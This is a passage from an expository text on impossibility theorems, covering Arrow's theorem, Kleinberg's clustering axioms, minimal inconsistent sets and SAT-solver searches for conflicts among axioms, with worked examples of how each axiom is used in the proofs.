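| After | ABC | BAC | 8 | 7 | 0 |

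B is ahead of A before the change and behind A after it, even though no voter changed their ranking of A and B. The two voters still preferred B to A and only moved C from between B and A to the bottom. IIA requires the social ranking of A and B to stay the same in this case, so the Borda count violates it.

The other conditions hold. Ranking options by points always gives a complete and transitive result. If everyone prefers $x$ to $y$, $x$ gets more points than $y$ from every voter. Even with only two voters, neither is a dictator. If one ranks the options ABC and the other BCA, B beats A by 3 points to 2. Voters who rank two options equally can split the points for those two places between them.

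The same numbers show a drawback of this rule. Suppose the two voters' true ranking is BAC, so that A wins by 8 points to 7. If they pretend to like A least, B wins by 7 to 6, even though three of the five voters put A first. Maskin defends the rule by arguing that C's position is useful evidence about how strongly people feel. Someone who places C between B and A probably sees a bigger difference between B and A than someone who places them next to each other.

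### Grading escape examples

The rules in the table all prove equally well that the axioms they violate are necessary, but some are more practical than others as ways out of Arrow's theorem. A club could use the Borda count, but no group that wanted to make a decision would adopt a rule that ties everything.

The constant tie is a poor solution partly because it breaks both Pareto and any weaker condition under which voters have some influence on the result. So it can't show whether a small departure from Pareto would avoid the impossibility. A better example would break the axiom as rarely and as mildly as possible.

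A poor example may also mean that nobody has looked hard enough for a better one. The textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* describes two other ways to break Pareto, which are to always reverse one person's preferences or to always place some fixed option $z$ at the top. To make an escape example from the fixed-option idea, we have to specify how to rank the other options. If there are three options in total, majority voting can rank the other two. The resulting rule breaks only Pareto, and voters still decide the order of those two options. With four options, majority voting can cycle among the other three, so the rule also breaks transitivity and is no longer an escape example.

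This rule is better than a constant tie, but few people would want it. To conclude that dropping Pareto never yields an attractive rule, we need a theorem about every rule that satisfies the remaining conditions, such as Wilson's or Mossel's.

A good escape example may apply only in some circumstances, as majority voting does when preferences are single-peaked. With two options, majority voting is hard to fault. Maskin cites Kenneth May's 1952 proof that it is the only rule that treats all voters equally, treats both options equally, and responds positively when someone's opinion of an option improves. With more options, if the choice is broken into two-way votes, whoever arranges the votes can sometimes decide the outcome. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the first round is A against B and B against C, then A and B go through and A wins the final. If the first round is A against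 C and B against C, then C and B go through and B wins. Charles Plott used this kind of path dependence in 1973 to clarify Arrow's reasons for wanting social preferences to be transitive.

The rule that requires unanimity is harder to judge. It never overrides anyone, but it doesn't rank most of the pairs of options people disagree about. How much that matters depends on whether the group can leave a question unsettled.

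### Kleinberg's clustering theorem

Clustering algorithms sort data into groups of similar items without being told what the groups are. A clustering function takes the distances between the points of a finite set and returns a partition, which puts each point in exactly one cluster. The distance between two different points must be positive and the same in both directions, but it may be longer than the route through a third point. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, showed that no clustering function satisfies all three of the following simple axioms.

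- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged.
- Richness: for every partition of the points, there are some distances for which the function returns it.
- Consistency: if no distance within a cluster increases and no distance between clusters decreases, the clusters stay the same.

Kleinberg's examples, each of which satisfies all the axioms but one, come from one algorithm, single linkage. It starts with each point in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other. It needs a stopping rule because it would otherwise put every point in one cluster.

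Suppose six houses stand on a road, at 0, 1, 5, 6, 10 and 11 km. Each of these versions of Kleinberg's stopping rules divides them into three neighbouring pairs:

| Stopping rule | Axiom it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at three clusters | Richness | It never returns two clusters or four |
| Join only across distances of 3 or less | Scale invariance | In miles, the 4 km gaps are about 2.5, so all six houses join |
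| Join only across distances up to a quarter of the largest | Consistency | If the last pair moves to 100 and 101 km, the first four houses join |

Each rule breaks one axiom and satisfies the other two. With a fixed number of clusters, rescaling doesn't change the order of the joins. Tightening the clusters and spreading them apart doesn't change it either, at least until the algorithm stops. With a fixed distance limit, we can produce any partition by putting points in the same cluster close together and keeping the others far apart. Tightening the clusters and spreading them apart can't push a link within a cluster over the limit or bring two clusters under it.

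When the limit is a quarter of the largest distance, rescaling the data also rescales the limit. Every partition is possible if there are at least three points. For example, connecting two distant points through a chain of short links can produce a single cluster.

With only two points, the quarter-distance rule never joins them, since the only distance is also the largest. No other rule can satisfy both scale invariance and richness here either. All possible distances between two points are rescalings of one another, so a scale-invariant function either always joins the points or always separates them, but richness requires both outcomes to be possible. As *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) points out, scale invariance and richness are enough for a contradiction in this case. The two-point case of Kleinberg's theorem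 therefore doesn't need the consistency axiom.

The same paper also states a result for more than two points that needs almost none of richness. Suppose a function satisfies scale invariance and consistency, and puts all the points in one cluster for some distances $d_1$. Let $d_2$ be any other distances. Multiply $d_2$ by a number $\beta$ small enough that every distance in $\beta d_2$ is at most the corresponding distance in $d_1$. Then

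$$f(d_2) = f(\beta d_2) = f(d_1),$$

where the first step uses scale invariance and the second uses consistency, because with a single cluster, shrinking any distance is a consistent change. So a function that ever returns one big cluster returns nothing else. Kleinberg's theorem follows immediately, since richness requires that partition and at least one other.

With four or more points, removing the single cluster from the partitions that richness requires doesn't make the axioms compatible. Kleinberg also proved that a function satisfying scale invariance and consistency never returns both a partition and a finer version of it. Such a function therefore can't return all the remaining partitions, even if we also remove the one with every point on its own.

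### Is the consistency axiom at fault?

All three stopping rules are practical, so grading them by practicality doesn't identify one axiom the way it does for Arrow's theorem. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, take this as a sign of a problem with the axioms. Every reasonable clustering function should satisfy axioms that are meant to define clustering, but each of these axioms is violated by some natural clustering function.

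They blame consistency in particular. Tightening the clusters and moving them apart should make us at least as confident in a clustering as before, but the axiom also requires that no other clustering becomes better. In their example, the data start with a good division into six clusters, but after a consistent change, a division into three is clearly better.

When the last pair of houses moves to 100 km, the first four houses look like one group and the distant pair like another. The quarter-distance rule groups them this way, which violates consistency. This makes the rule a strong escape example, because we would want a rule to violate consistency here.

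Ackerman and Ben-David solve this by scoring clusterings instead of choosing one. Under their version of consistency, a consistent change never makes a clustering's score worse. Scale invariance means that rescaling the distances doesn't affect scores, and richness means that each partition, apart from the two trivial ones, scores best for some distances. These three requirements are compatible.

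Weakest link, one of their measures, divides the longest hop needed to travel between members of the same cluster without leaving it by the shortest distance between clusters. Lower scores are better. The three pairs of houses score $1/4$ at first, while combining the first two pairs gives $4/4 = 1$. After the last pair moves, the three pairs still score $1/4$, but the combined version now scores better, at $4/94$, or about 0.04.

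The measure Ackerman and Ben-David use in their proof, relative margin, doesn't quite work as they define it. It takes one centre from each cluster and divides every other point's distance to its nearest centre by its distance to the second nearest. The score is the lowest average of these ratios over all choices of centres, and again lower is better. If the clusters are $\{x, y\}$ and $\{z\}$, with $x$ and $y$ at distance 2 from each other and at distance 1 from $z$, the score is $1/2$. Bringing $x$ and $y$ to distance 1 is a consistent change, but it worsens the score to 1, because a point's nearest centre may belong to another cluster. The axioms are still compatible, because weakest link satisfies them all.

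Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018), in *Clustering Redemption*, also think consistency is too strong, but they object that Ackerman and Ben-David's replacement is too weak. People usually score clusterings to pick the best one, and the replacement doesn't require the best clustering to remain the best even when the natural number of clusters hasn't changed. The version in *Clustering Redemption* requires the partition to stay the same after a consistent change unless the natural number of clusters changes.

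The natural number of clusters is the one at which the cost of the best clustering falls by the largest proportion, compared with having one cluster fewer. For single linkage, the cost is the total length of the links. For the six houses, it is 11 km with one cluster, 7 km with two and 3 km with three. The drop from 7 to 3 is proportionally the largest, so the natural number is three. After the last pair moves, the cost is 101 km with one cluster and still 7 km with two, so the natural number becomes two. The new axiom therefore allows the partition to change.

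Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove that single linkage with this way of choosing the number of clusters satisfies all three axioms, again with the trivial partitions excluded. The k-means method, which chooses centres to minimise squared distances, satisfies them only on data with well-separated clusters of similar size. Their axiom still seems too permissive, because the function may return a completely unrelated partition if the natural number of clusters changes. They mention a stricter version that would require the new partition to split or merge the old clusters.

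*How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) argues that richness is also at fault, because it makes clustering hard to learn in general, besides conflicting with consistency. It also reports that the impossibility remains if we weaken consistency so that clusters may split after a consistent change but not otherwise alter. The impossibility disappears if we also weaken richness by no longer requiring the partition in which every point is alone. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018), however, weakens richness for networks, where some points have no direct link, by requiring only partitions whose clusters are connected. This weaker richness still contradicts the original consistency axiom.

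Consistency is probably still the best of the three axioms to relax, since the houses give us a reason to reject it that is independent of the theorem. But Kleinberg's unlisted assumption that the output is a single partition may matter more. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) allows the output to be a hierarchy instead, a tree of clusters nested inside larger ones. Richness then requires that each partition appear in the tree for some choice of distances. Consistency requires that any partition in the tree remain there when we tighten its clusters and move them apart.

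Uncountably many methods satisfy these versions of the axioms and also ignore how the points are labelled. One is single linkage without a stopping rule, provided it makes tied joins simultaneously. For the houses in their original positions, the tree contains the three pairs, which then all join at once. After the last pair moves, the tree still contains the three pairs but gains a cluster of the first four houses, so we no longer have to choose between the old clustering and the new one.

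Someone who needs a single partition still has to choose which axiom to give up. Building a tree and then cutting it is a clustering function in Kleinberg's sense, so his theorem applies to the whole procedure. The same is true of scoring every partition and picking the best. Kleinberg's three stopping rules are ways of cutting the single-linkage tree, and each violates a different axiom.

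## Finding the minimal inconsistent sets, by hand and by computer

Looking for an escape example for each axiom works well when a list of axioms contains a single conflict. A longer list can contain several conflicts that overlap, and then the results are easy to misread. Hunter and Konieczny (2008), in *Measuring Inconsistency through Minimal Inconsistent Sets*, give an example that we can simplify to four statements:

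- A: Ann is out.
- B: Ann is in.
- C: Ann or Dan is in.
- D: Dan is out.

A contradicts B, and A also contradicts C and D together, so the minimal inconsistent sets are {A, B} and {A, C, D}. Only A has an escape example (Ann is in and Dan is out), because dropping B, C or D on its own leaves one of the two conflicts in place. Each of those three therefore looks redundant, but dropping all three would remove the contradiction, because A is consistent on its own.

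### Deleting axioms one at a time

The deletion algorithm avoids this mistake by updating the list after each test.

1. Start with a list of axioms known to be inconsistent.
2. Remove an axiom that you haven't tested yet.
3. Check whether the remaining axioms are still inconsistent. If they are, leave the axiom out for good. If they aren't, put it back.
4. Repeat until you have tested every axiom.

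The remaining axioms form a minimal inconsistent set. They are inconsistent because we discard an axiom only when the others still conflict. The set is minimal because we put an axiom back only when the others were consistent, and deleting more axioms later can't make a consistent list inconsistent.

Suppose we test the four statements in alphabetical order. Without A, the rest are consistent, so we put A back. Without B, the conflict among A, C and D remains, so we discard B. C and D are then both needed, which leaves {A, C, D}. If we go in reverse order, we discard D and then C, which leaves {A, B}. A single run finds only one minimal set, and which one it finds depends on the order.

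To check an axiom by hand, we drop it and either prove that the remaining axioms still conflict or find an example that satisfies them all. If we can do neither, we have to keep the axiom without knowing whether it is needed.

### From conflicts to ways out

To make an inconsistent list of axioms consistent, we have to remove at least one axiom from every minimal inconsistent set, a result that Hunter and Konieczny credit to Reiter. The list stays inconsistent if it still contains all of any one of these sets. Removing an axiom from each set is enough, because every inconsistent list contains a minimal inconsistent set.

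A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection. The minimal correction sets are the hitting sets of the minimal inconsistent sets that would miss at least one of them if we left out any member. In the example, removing A resolves both conflicts because A belongs to both. If we keep A, we have to remove B and either C or D. The minimal correction sets are therefore {A}, {B, C} and {B, D}.

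The same procedure works in reverse. A group that hits all three correction sets must contain A and either B or both C and D. This gives {A, B} and {A, C, D}, the sets we started with.

This is useful even if nobody has a complete list of conflicts. The axioms that a voting method violates include at least one member of every minimal inconsistent set. If a method violates only B and C, every conflict must involve B or C.

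A isn't necessarily the statement to reject, even though it is the only one whose removal alone restores consistency. If we have just searched the house without finding Ann, we should keep A and give up B and one other statement. Arrow's theorem has a single minimal inconsistent set, so each axiom is a correction set on its own, and counting removals doesn't favour any of them.

### Sharing out the blame

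Hunter and Konieczny wanted to measure how much each statement contributes to an inconsistency, for instance when people submit conflicting requirements for a new computer system. They divide one unit of blame equally among the members of each minimal inconsistent set and add up each statement's shares:

$$\text{blame}(\alpha) = \sum_{M \ni \alpha} \frac{1}{|M|}.$$

The sum covers every minimal inconsistent set $M$ that contains $\alpha$, and $|M|$ is the number of statements in $M$. In our example, A gets $\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac56$, B gets $\tfrac12$, and C and D get $\tfrac13$ each.

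They show that these shares are an instance of the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project. Suppose we add the statements to an empty list in random order and blame each conflict on whichever of its statements we add last. In the conflict between A and B, each is equally likely to come last, so we blame each half the time. In the conflict among A, C and D, we blame each a third of the time.

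If there is only one minimal inconsistent set, with $m$ members, each member gets $1/m$, so each of Arrow's five conditions gets $1/5$. The members of a single minimal set play interchangeable roles in the conflict, so any other formula that treats interchangeable members alike will also give them equal shares. One such formula is the Banzhaf value, which *Decomposing Inconsistencies* (2025) mentions as an alternative. It averages over all subsets of the other statements instead of all orders. In the example with statements A to D, it gives A $\tfrac34$, B $\tfrac12$, and C and D $\tfrac14$ each.

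The shares also depend on how we divide the statements. If we combine C and D into one statement, A's share rises from $\tfrac56$ to 1, although the facts about Ann and Dan are the same. Splitting Arrow's social ordering condition into completeness and transitivity lowers the share of each of his other conditions from $1/5$ to $1/6$. Hunter and Konieczny accept this dependence for computer requirements, where two separate demands differ from a single demand for both. Accepting it makes less sense for Arrow's theorem, where the number of conditions depends partly on how the theorem is presented.

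### Arrow's theorem as a search problem

If a problem is finite, a computer can do the consistency checks. The usual tool is a SAT solver, a program that takes constraints on true-or-false variables and either finds values that meet them all or proves that none exist. Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, used a SAT solver to prove Arrow's theorem.

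The first case has two voters, three options and no ties. Each voter has 6 possible rankings, so there are $6 \times 6 = 36$ profiles. A rule assigns one of the 6 rankings to each profile, so there are $6^{36}$ candidate rules, or about $10^{28}$, which is too many to check one by one.

We can describe the problem to a solver with a variable for each profile and each pair of options $x$ and $y$. The variable is true if society ranks $x$ above $y$ in that profile. Each of Arrow's conditions becomes a set of constraints on these variables. IIA, for example, requires the variables for a pair to match in any two profiles where each of the two voters ranks that pair the same way in both. Any values that met all the constraints would describe a rule that refutes Arrow's theorem, but the solver establishes that no such values exist.

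IIA makes the problem small enough to solve by hand. It requires society's ranking of a pair to depend only on how the voters rank that pair, and two voters can rank a pair in four ways. With three pairs, a rule is therefore a list of 12 yes-or-no answers. Pareto fixes the six answers for cases where the voters agree, which leaves $2^6 = 64$ possible lists.

Suppose voter 1 gets her way when she prefers A to B and voter 2 prefers B to A. Let voter 1 rank the options ABC and voter 2 rank them BCA. Society puts A above B, and by Pareto it puts B above C, so it must put A above C. Voter 1 therefore also gets her way on A against C. Similar profiles settle the remaining disagreements in her favour, which makes her a dictator. If voter 2 wins the original disagreement, the same reasoning makes voter 2 a dictator. Solvers work in a broadly similar way. They try a value, follow its consequences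 and backtrack if they reach a contradiction. Tang and Lin also wrote their own backtracking program, which took less than a second to find the two dictatorships and no other rules.

Tang and Lin extend the result to every size by proving by hand that any larger counterexample would yield a smaller one. If a rule covers four or more options, we can remove one by putting it at the bottom of everyone's ranking, applying the rule, and deleting it from the result. If a rule covers three or more voters, we can remove one by making that voter copy another. The smaller rule immediately satisfies Pareto and IIA. It is harder to prove that, for some choice of option or of voters, the smaller rule still has no dictator.

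They also listed every rule that satisfies IIA in the small case, without requiring Pareto or non-dictatorship. Chatterjee and Sen report that there are only 94. Mossel's classification accounts for all of them: 6 always return the same ranking, 84 let the voters affect only the order of two neighbouring options in an otherwise fixed ranking, and 4 always follow or always reverse one voter's ranking.

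Tang and Lin found a new theorem about IIA by reading through this short list. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) explains that the theorem implies both Arrow's and Wilson's. Chatterjee and Sen believe that nobody could have conjectured it without a computer, and say it shows how powerful IIA is. But the count of 94 also assumes that society's preferences are always transitive. IIA alone allows $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ lists of answers, and transitivity eliminates 4,002 of them. The result therefore shows how little IIA and transitivity allow together, rather than how powerful IIA is by itself.

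### Searching a million combinations of axioms

Geist and Endriss adapted this method to look for new impossibility theorems. They studied how to rank sets of objects, given a ranking of the objects themselves, for someone who will receive one object from the set but can't control which. A voter is in this position when an election might end in a tie between several candidates. Number the objects from best to worst, starting with 1. Two principles seem reasonable:

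- The Gärdenfors principle: adding an object that is better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes the set worse.
- Independence (a different condition from Arrow's): if one set is strictly better than another, adding the same new object to both doesn't reverse their order.

Kannai and Peleg proved in 1984 that, with six or more objects, no complete and transitive ranking of sets satisfies both principles.

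The proof first shows that every set is exactly as good as the set containing only its best and worst members. For example, {2, 3} is better than {3}, so adding 1 to both makes {1, 2, 3} at least as good as {1, 3}. {1, 2} is worse than {1}, so adding 3 to both makes {1, 2, 3} no better than {1, 3}.

If {3} is better than {2, 5}, then adding 6 to both makes {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. Filling in the objects between the best and the worst of each set makes {3, 4, 5, 6} at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. This violates the Gärdenfors principle, because 2 is better than everything in {3, 4, 5, 6}. So {2, 5} must be at least as good as {3}, and therefore better than {4}. Adding 1 to {2, 5} and {4} and filling in again makes {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. This also violates the principle, because 5 is worse than everything in {1, 2, 3, 4}.

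The proof relies on completeness when it concludes that {2, 5} is at least as good as {3} because {3} isn't better. Without completeness, we can avoid the contradiction by ranking one set at least as high as another only when its best member is at least as good as the other's best and its worst is at least as good as the other's worst. This ranking is transitive and satisfies both principles for any number of objects, but it doesn't rank {3} and {2, 5} against each other.

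Six objects form 63 non-empty sets, which can be ranked in about $1.5 \times 10^{97}$ ways. Encoding the problem for a SAT solver takes at most 4,005 variables, and the solver confirmed the impossibility in about five seconds.

Tang and Lin needed new reduction lemmas for each theorem, but Geist and Endriss proved a single result that covers any axiom of a certain form. Roughly, such an axiom can apply to all objects and sets, but it can require an object to exist only within a set already named in the axiom. It therefore remains true when we remove objects. If some ranking satisfied the axioms for nine objects, the part of it that covers six of those objects would satisfy them too, so an impossibility for six objects extends to every larger number.

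They then took 20 axioms from the literature and considered every combination for up to eight objects, about 8.4 million cases. Checking every case at one second each would have taken about 100 days. But inconsistent combinations stay inconsistent when we add axioms or objects, and consistent ones stay consistent when we remove them. They used these facts to skip cases and finished in about a day.

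There are 312,432 inconsistent combinations of axioms, about 30% of all combinations. Each contains at least one of 84 minimal impossibilities. An impossibility is minimal if dropping any one axiom makes the rest compatible at the given number of objects, and if all its axioms are compatible for any smaller number.

The assumption that the individual objects have a strict ranking is in all 84 sets. By the hitting-set rule, dropping it would make all 20 axioms compatible, at least for up to eight objects. But most of the other axioms would then have nothing to apply to, so dropping it isn't a useful solution. All but one of the sets include some form of independence. The exception is a direct clash between an axiom that favours uncertainty and one that opposes it.

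Two axioms occur in none of the 84. One requires each set to be at least as good as itself, and the other is a technical condition on sets with an even number of members.

### An impossibility that contradicted a published theorem

Impossibility No. 16 combines independence with three other conditions on the ranking of sets, which must also be transitive:

- Simple dominance: the better of two objects alone is better than the pair, and the pair is better than the worse object alone.
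- Simple uncertainty aversion: a middling object alone is better than a pair containing one better and one worse object.
- Simple top monotonicity: if two objects are both better than a third, pairing the third with the better of the two gives the better set.

These conflict as soon as there are four objects. By uncertainty aversion, {2} is better than {1, 3}. Adding 4 to both makes {2, 4} at least as good as {1, 3, 4}. By dominance, {3, 4} is better than {4}. Adding 1 to both makes {1, 3, 4} at least as good as {1, 4}, and {1, 4} is better than {2, 4} by top monotonicity. So {1, 3, 4} is better than {2, 4}, a contradiction.

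Geist and Endriss also used the computer to construct an escape example for each of the four conditions. In this table, 13 stands for {1, 3}, and an equals sign marks a tie.

| Condition broken | Ranking of all 15 sets, best first | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dominance | 1, 2, 3, 4, 12, 13, 23, 14, 24, 34, 123, 124, 134, 234, 1234 | 4 is above 34 |
| Independence | 1, 12, 2, 13, 23, 3, 123, 14, 24, 124, 34, 4, 134, 234, 1234 | 34 is above 4, but 134 is below 14 |
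| Simple uncertainty aversion | 1, 12, 13 = 123, 2, 23, 3, 14 = 124 = 134 = 1234, 24 = 234, 34, 4 | 13 is above 2 |
| Simple top monotonicity | 1, 12, 2, 13 = 123, 23, 3, 14 = 24 = 124 = 134 = 234 = 1234, 34, 4 | 14 ties with 24 |

(The published version of the ranking that breaks uncertainty aversion omits {1, 3, 4}, but independence forces it to tie with {1, 4}.)

Each ranking violates its condition at a comparison that the proof uses. All four rankings are complete, but the proof doesn't assume completeness, so allowing incomplete rankings doesn't avoid the impossibility. The incomplete ranking that avoids the Kannai-Peleg impossibility, for example, violates uncertainty aversion because it leaves {2} and {1, 3} unranked.

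In 2000, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu published a theorem that these same four conditions characterise the min-max ordering, which compares the worst members of two sets first and uses the best members to break ties. Arlegi pointed out in 2003 that this ordering violates independence. It ranks {2} above {1, 3} because 2 is better than 3. Adding 4 to both sets makes their worst members tie, so {1, 3, 4} ranks above {2, 4} because 1 is better than 2. Arlegi's correction left open whether some other ranking satisfies the four conditions, and Geist and Endriss proved that none does.

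### Minimal sets of axioms and minimal sets of instances

So far we have removed whole axioms, but a solver works with many separate constraints, each of which applies an axiom to a particular case. We can also look for a minimal inconsistent set of these constraints, which identifies specific applications of the axioms that together produce a contradiction.

*Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) studied two axioms for voting rules that choose a single winner. Condorcet-consistency requires the rule to elect any candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head. Participation requires that nobody gets a worse result by voting than by staying home. Moulin had proved that the axioms conflict when there are at least 4 candidates and 25 voters. Brandt and colleagues reduced the number of voters to 12.

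We learn nothing new from the minimal set of axioms, which contains just Condorcet-consistency and participation, but the minimal set of instances gives a proof that people can read. The proof starts with ten voters. Two rank the candidates ABDC, two DCAB, three BDCA and three CABD. Swapping A with D and B with C leaves this electorate unchanged, so we can assume that A or B wins. Two more voters then join, both ranking the candidates ABCD. By participation, the winner is still A or B.

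- If A wins, remove two BDCA voters, who like A least, and add an ACDB voter, who likes A best. A must still win, but C now beats every other candidate by 6 votes to 5.
- If B wins, remove one DCAB voter, who likes B least, and two CABD voters, who like only D less than B. The winner must be B or D.
  - If it is B, add two BADC voters. B must still win, but A now beats everyone.
  - If it is D, remove an ABCD voter and add three DCBA voters. D must still win, but B now beats everyone.

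To find such a short proof, Brandt and colleagues grouped the constraints by election and looked for a minimal inconsistent set of groups, then for a minimal inconsistent set of constraints within those groups. The resulting sets were often ten times smaller than those found without grouping.

They also had to make the search manageable, so they first assumed that the winner depends only on the margins in head-to-head contests. The resulting proof used only 10 of the 24 possible rankings, and every electorate in it contained the same four voters. They searched again within those limits but without the assumption about margins, and found a proof that covers all voting rules, so the conflict doesn't depend on that assumption.

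With 11 voters and 4 candidates, the axioms are compatible. The solver produced a rule as a table that gives a winner for each of 1,204,215 possible patterns of head-to-head margins. In 99.8% of them, an existing method called maximin could choose the same winner. Maximin picks a candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad.

A minimal set of instances shows where a conflict arises, but there may be other such sets. If we exempted the elections in this proof from the participation axiom, the axioms might still conflict elsewhere.

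Instances can also suggest how to divide an axiom into parts. If a rule can return several tied winners, an optimistic voter might judge the result by the best of them and a pessimistic voter by the worst. Proofs that only add voters work for the optimistic version of participation, and those that only remove voters work for the pessimistic version. Brandt and colleagues show that Condorcet-consistency conflicts with the optimistic version when there are at least 17 voters, and with the pessimistic version when there are at least 14.

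Dividing axioms into weaker ones can reveal conflicts that don't appear in a minimal set of stronger axioms. In *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022) studied resoluteness, which requires a single winner in every election. Resoluteness conflicts with treating all voters alike and all candidates alike, because equal treatment requires a three-way tie when three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB. If we add expansion consistency, which requires a candidate who wins in two separate fields to win when the fields are combined, the deletion algorithm can discard it because the other three axioms already conflict.

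Resoluteness is so strong that the original axioms contradict each other even without expansion consistency. Holliday and colleagues weaken resoluteness so that it no longer conflicts with equal treatment. One version requires only that the number of winners not increase when a new candidate enters and loses head-to-head to an existing winner. Even this version conflicts with a weak form of expansion consistency, which requires an existing winner to remain a winner after beating a new candidate head-to-head.

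### Where the search can mislead

Counting how often an axiom appears in a list of minimal sets is a poor way to measure its importance. Some of the 20 axioms that Geist and Endriss tested imply others, so the same conflict can appear several times. For example, the Gärdenfors principle implies simple dominance, so any conflict involving simple dominance has a counterpart involving the Gärdenfors principle, unless a smaller conflict makes that counterpart redundant. Testing more versions of independence would also produce more impossibilities involving independence.

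Whether an axiom is necessary can also depend on the number of objects. Geist and Endriss found that strict independence, simple uncertainty aversion and an axiom called monotone consistency conflict for five objects if the ranking of sets is complete and transitive. Completeness is necessary for the conflict with five objects but not with six, so anyone who stopped at five would wrongly conclude that allowing incomplete rankings avoids the conflict for larger numbers too.

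A small case can also contain no conflict. The Copeland method scores each candidate by head-to-head wins minus losses. Holliday and colleagues show that it satisfies both the weakened resoluteness condition and the weak form of expansion consistency when there are at most four candidates and an odd number of voters, so these axioms conflict only outside that range.

Sometimes we can't extend a result from a small case to larger ones. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that choose a single winner from three or more options, allow any option to win and never reward voters for misreporting their preferences. Every such rule is a dictatorship if voters can have any strict ranking. Chatterjee and Sen used a solver to check which smaller collections of rankings also force a dictatorship. None does with three options, but quite small collections are enough when there are more. They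 add that the method is unlikely to help with lotteries or divisible goods, because these problems have infinitely many cases even with few people and options.

Finally, the search only tests assumptions entered as separate axioms. Geist and Endriss listed completeness and transitivity separately for the ranking of sets, so they could discover that many of their impossibilities don't need completeness. For the ranking of individual objects, they combined completeness, transitivity and the absence of ties into one axiom. That axiom appears in all 84 impossibilities, but we can't tell from the search which parts of it are necessary. Tang and Lin considered only rules that return a ranking without ties, so their program couldn't test whether that requirement was necessary.

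Geist and Endriss assume that a set represents objects from which a person will receive one, without controlling which. If people could choose, adding a worse object to a set would do no harm, and there would be little reason to accept the Gärdenfors principle.

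## Tracing where each axiom is used in the proof

So far we have tested axioms without examining the proof. By reading it line by line, we can see where the argument would fail if we dropped an axiom, and how much of the conclusion would remain.

1. Beside each inference, write down the axioms it uses, including any hidden in definitions.
2. Note the exact case: which options, which voters and which preferences.
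3. Delete any axiom that appears nowhere. The same proof then establishes the theorem without it.
4. If an axiom appears only in special cases, replace it with a weaker one that covers just those cases.

It helps to introduce each axiom as late as possible. *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory* (2014), for example, assumes three options, unrestricted domain and IIA throughout its proof of Arrow's theorem, but adds the Pareto condition only in the subsection that needs it.

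### Arrow's theorem by decisive groups

The first proof in *Arrow’s impossibility result* closely follows Arrow's own from 1963 and concerns decisive groups of voters. A group is decisive for A over B if society strictly prefers A to B whenever all the members do, whatever anybody else prefers. It is almost decisive if society strictly prefers A to B whenever all the members do and everyone else strictly prefers B to A.

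A group that is decisive over one pair of options is decisive over every pair. Suppose a group G is almost decisive for A over B, and let C be a third option. Suppose also that the members of G rank A above B and B above C, while everyone else ranks B above both A and C.

- Such a profile exists (unrestricted domain, at least three options).
- Society prefers A to B, because G is almost decisive.
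- Society prefers B to C, because everyone does (Pareto).
- So society prefers A to C (transitivity of strict preference).
- We left open how the outsiders rank A against C, and the position of B can't affect society's ranking of that pair. So society prefers A to C whenever all of G does (IIA).

G is now decisive for A over C. Suppose G's members rank C first, A second and B third, and everyone else puts A below both B and C. By the same reasoning, G is also decisive for C over B. Repeating these two steps covers all six ordered pairs of A, B and C, and we can add further options one at a time.

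Decisive groups also shrink. Suppose G is decisive and has at least two members. Divide it into two smaller groups, G1 and G2, with these rankings:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G1 | ABC |
| G2 | CAB |
| Everyone else | BCA |

Society prefers A to B because all of G does. By completeness, society either prefers C to B or ranks B at least as high as C. If it prefers C to B, then G2 is almost decisive for C over B by IIA, since only G2 has that preference. If it ranks B at least as high as C, then transitivity puts A strictly above C. Only G1 prefers A to C, so G1 is almost decisive for that pair. Either way, a smaller group is almost decisive for one pair, and spreading makes it decisive for every pair.

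The Pareto axiom makes the whole electorate decisive. If the electorate is finite, we can keep shrinking the decisive group until it contains only one voter, who is a dictator.

| Assumption | Spreading | Shrinking | Reaching one voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Every move | Supplies the profile | |
| Pareto | Every move | | Makes the electorate decisive |
| IIA | Every move | Both cases | |
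| Transitivity | Strict preferences only | Across a possible tie | |
| Completeness | | Once | |
| Finitely many voters | | | Ends the shrinking |
| Non-dictatorship | | | Contradicts the result |

### What we can delete or weaken

Many statements of Arrow's theorem assume a finite number of options. Each move involves only three options, so this assumption doesn't appear in the table and we can delete it.

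The textbook chapter points out that the shrinking step doesn't need the preferences of the voters outside G, and leaves the proof as an exercise. So although the step uses the same three rankings as Condorcet's cycle, this doesn't show that the impossibility is just Condorcet's paradox. One solution to the exercise is to specify only that members of G1 prefer A to both B and C, and that members of G2 prefer both A and C to B. Society prefers A to B in every such profile. If it also always prefers A to C, then G1 is decisive for A over C. Otherwise, in some profile society ranks C at least as high as A, and therefore above B. The specified preferences don't limit how anyone outside G2 ranks C against B, so G2 is decisive for C over B.

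The proof uses unrestricted domain only to supply a few patterns of preferences over three options at a time. Le Breton and Weymark note that in economic problems even these profiles may not exist. Some of them are missing, for example, when preferences are single-peaked. Both versions of the shrinking step rely on rankings that put each of the three options last, but a voter with single-peaked preferences never puts the middle option last, so the step fails. It has to fail because majority voting satisfies the other conditions on that domain.

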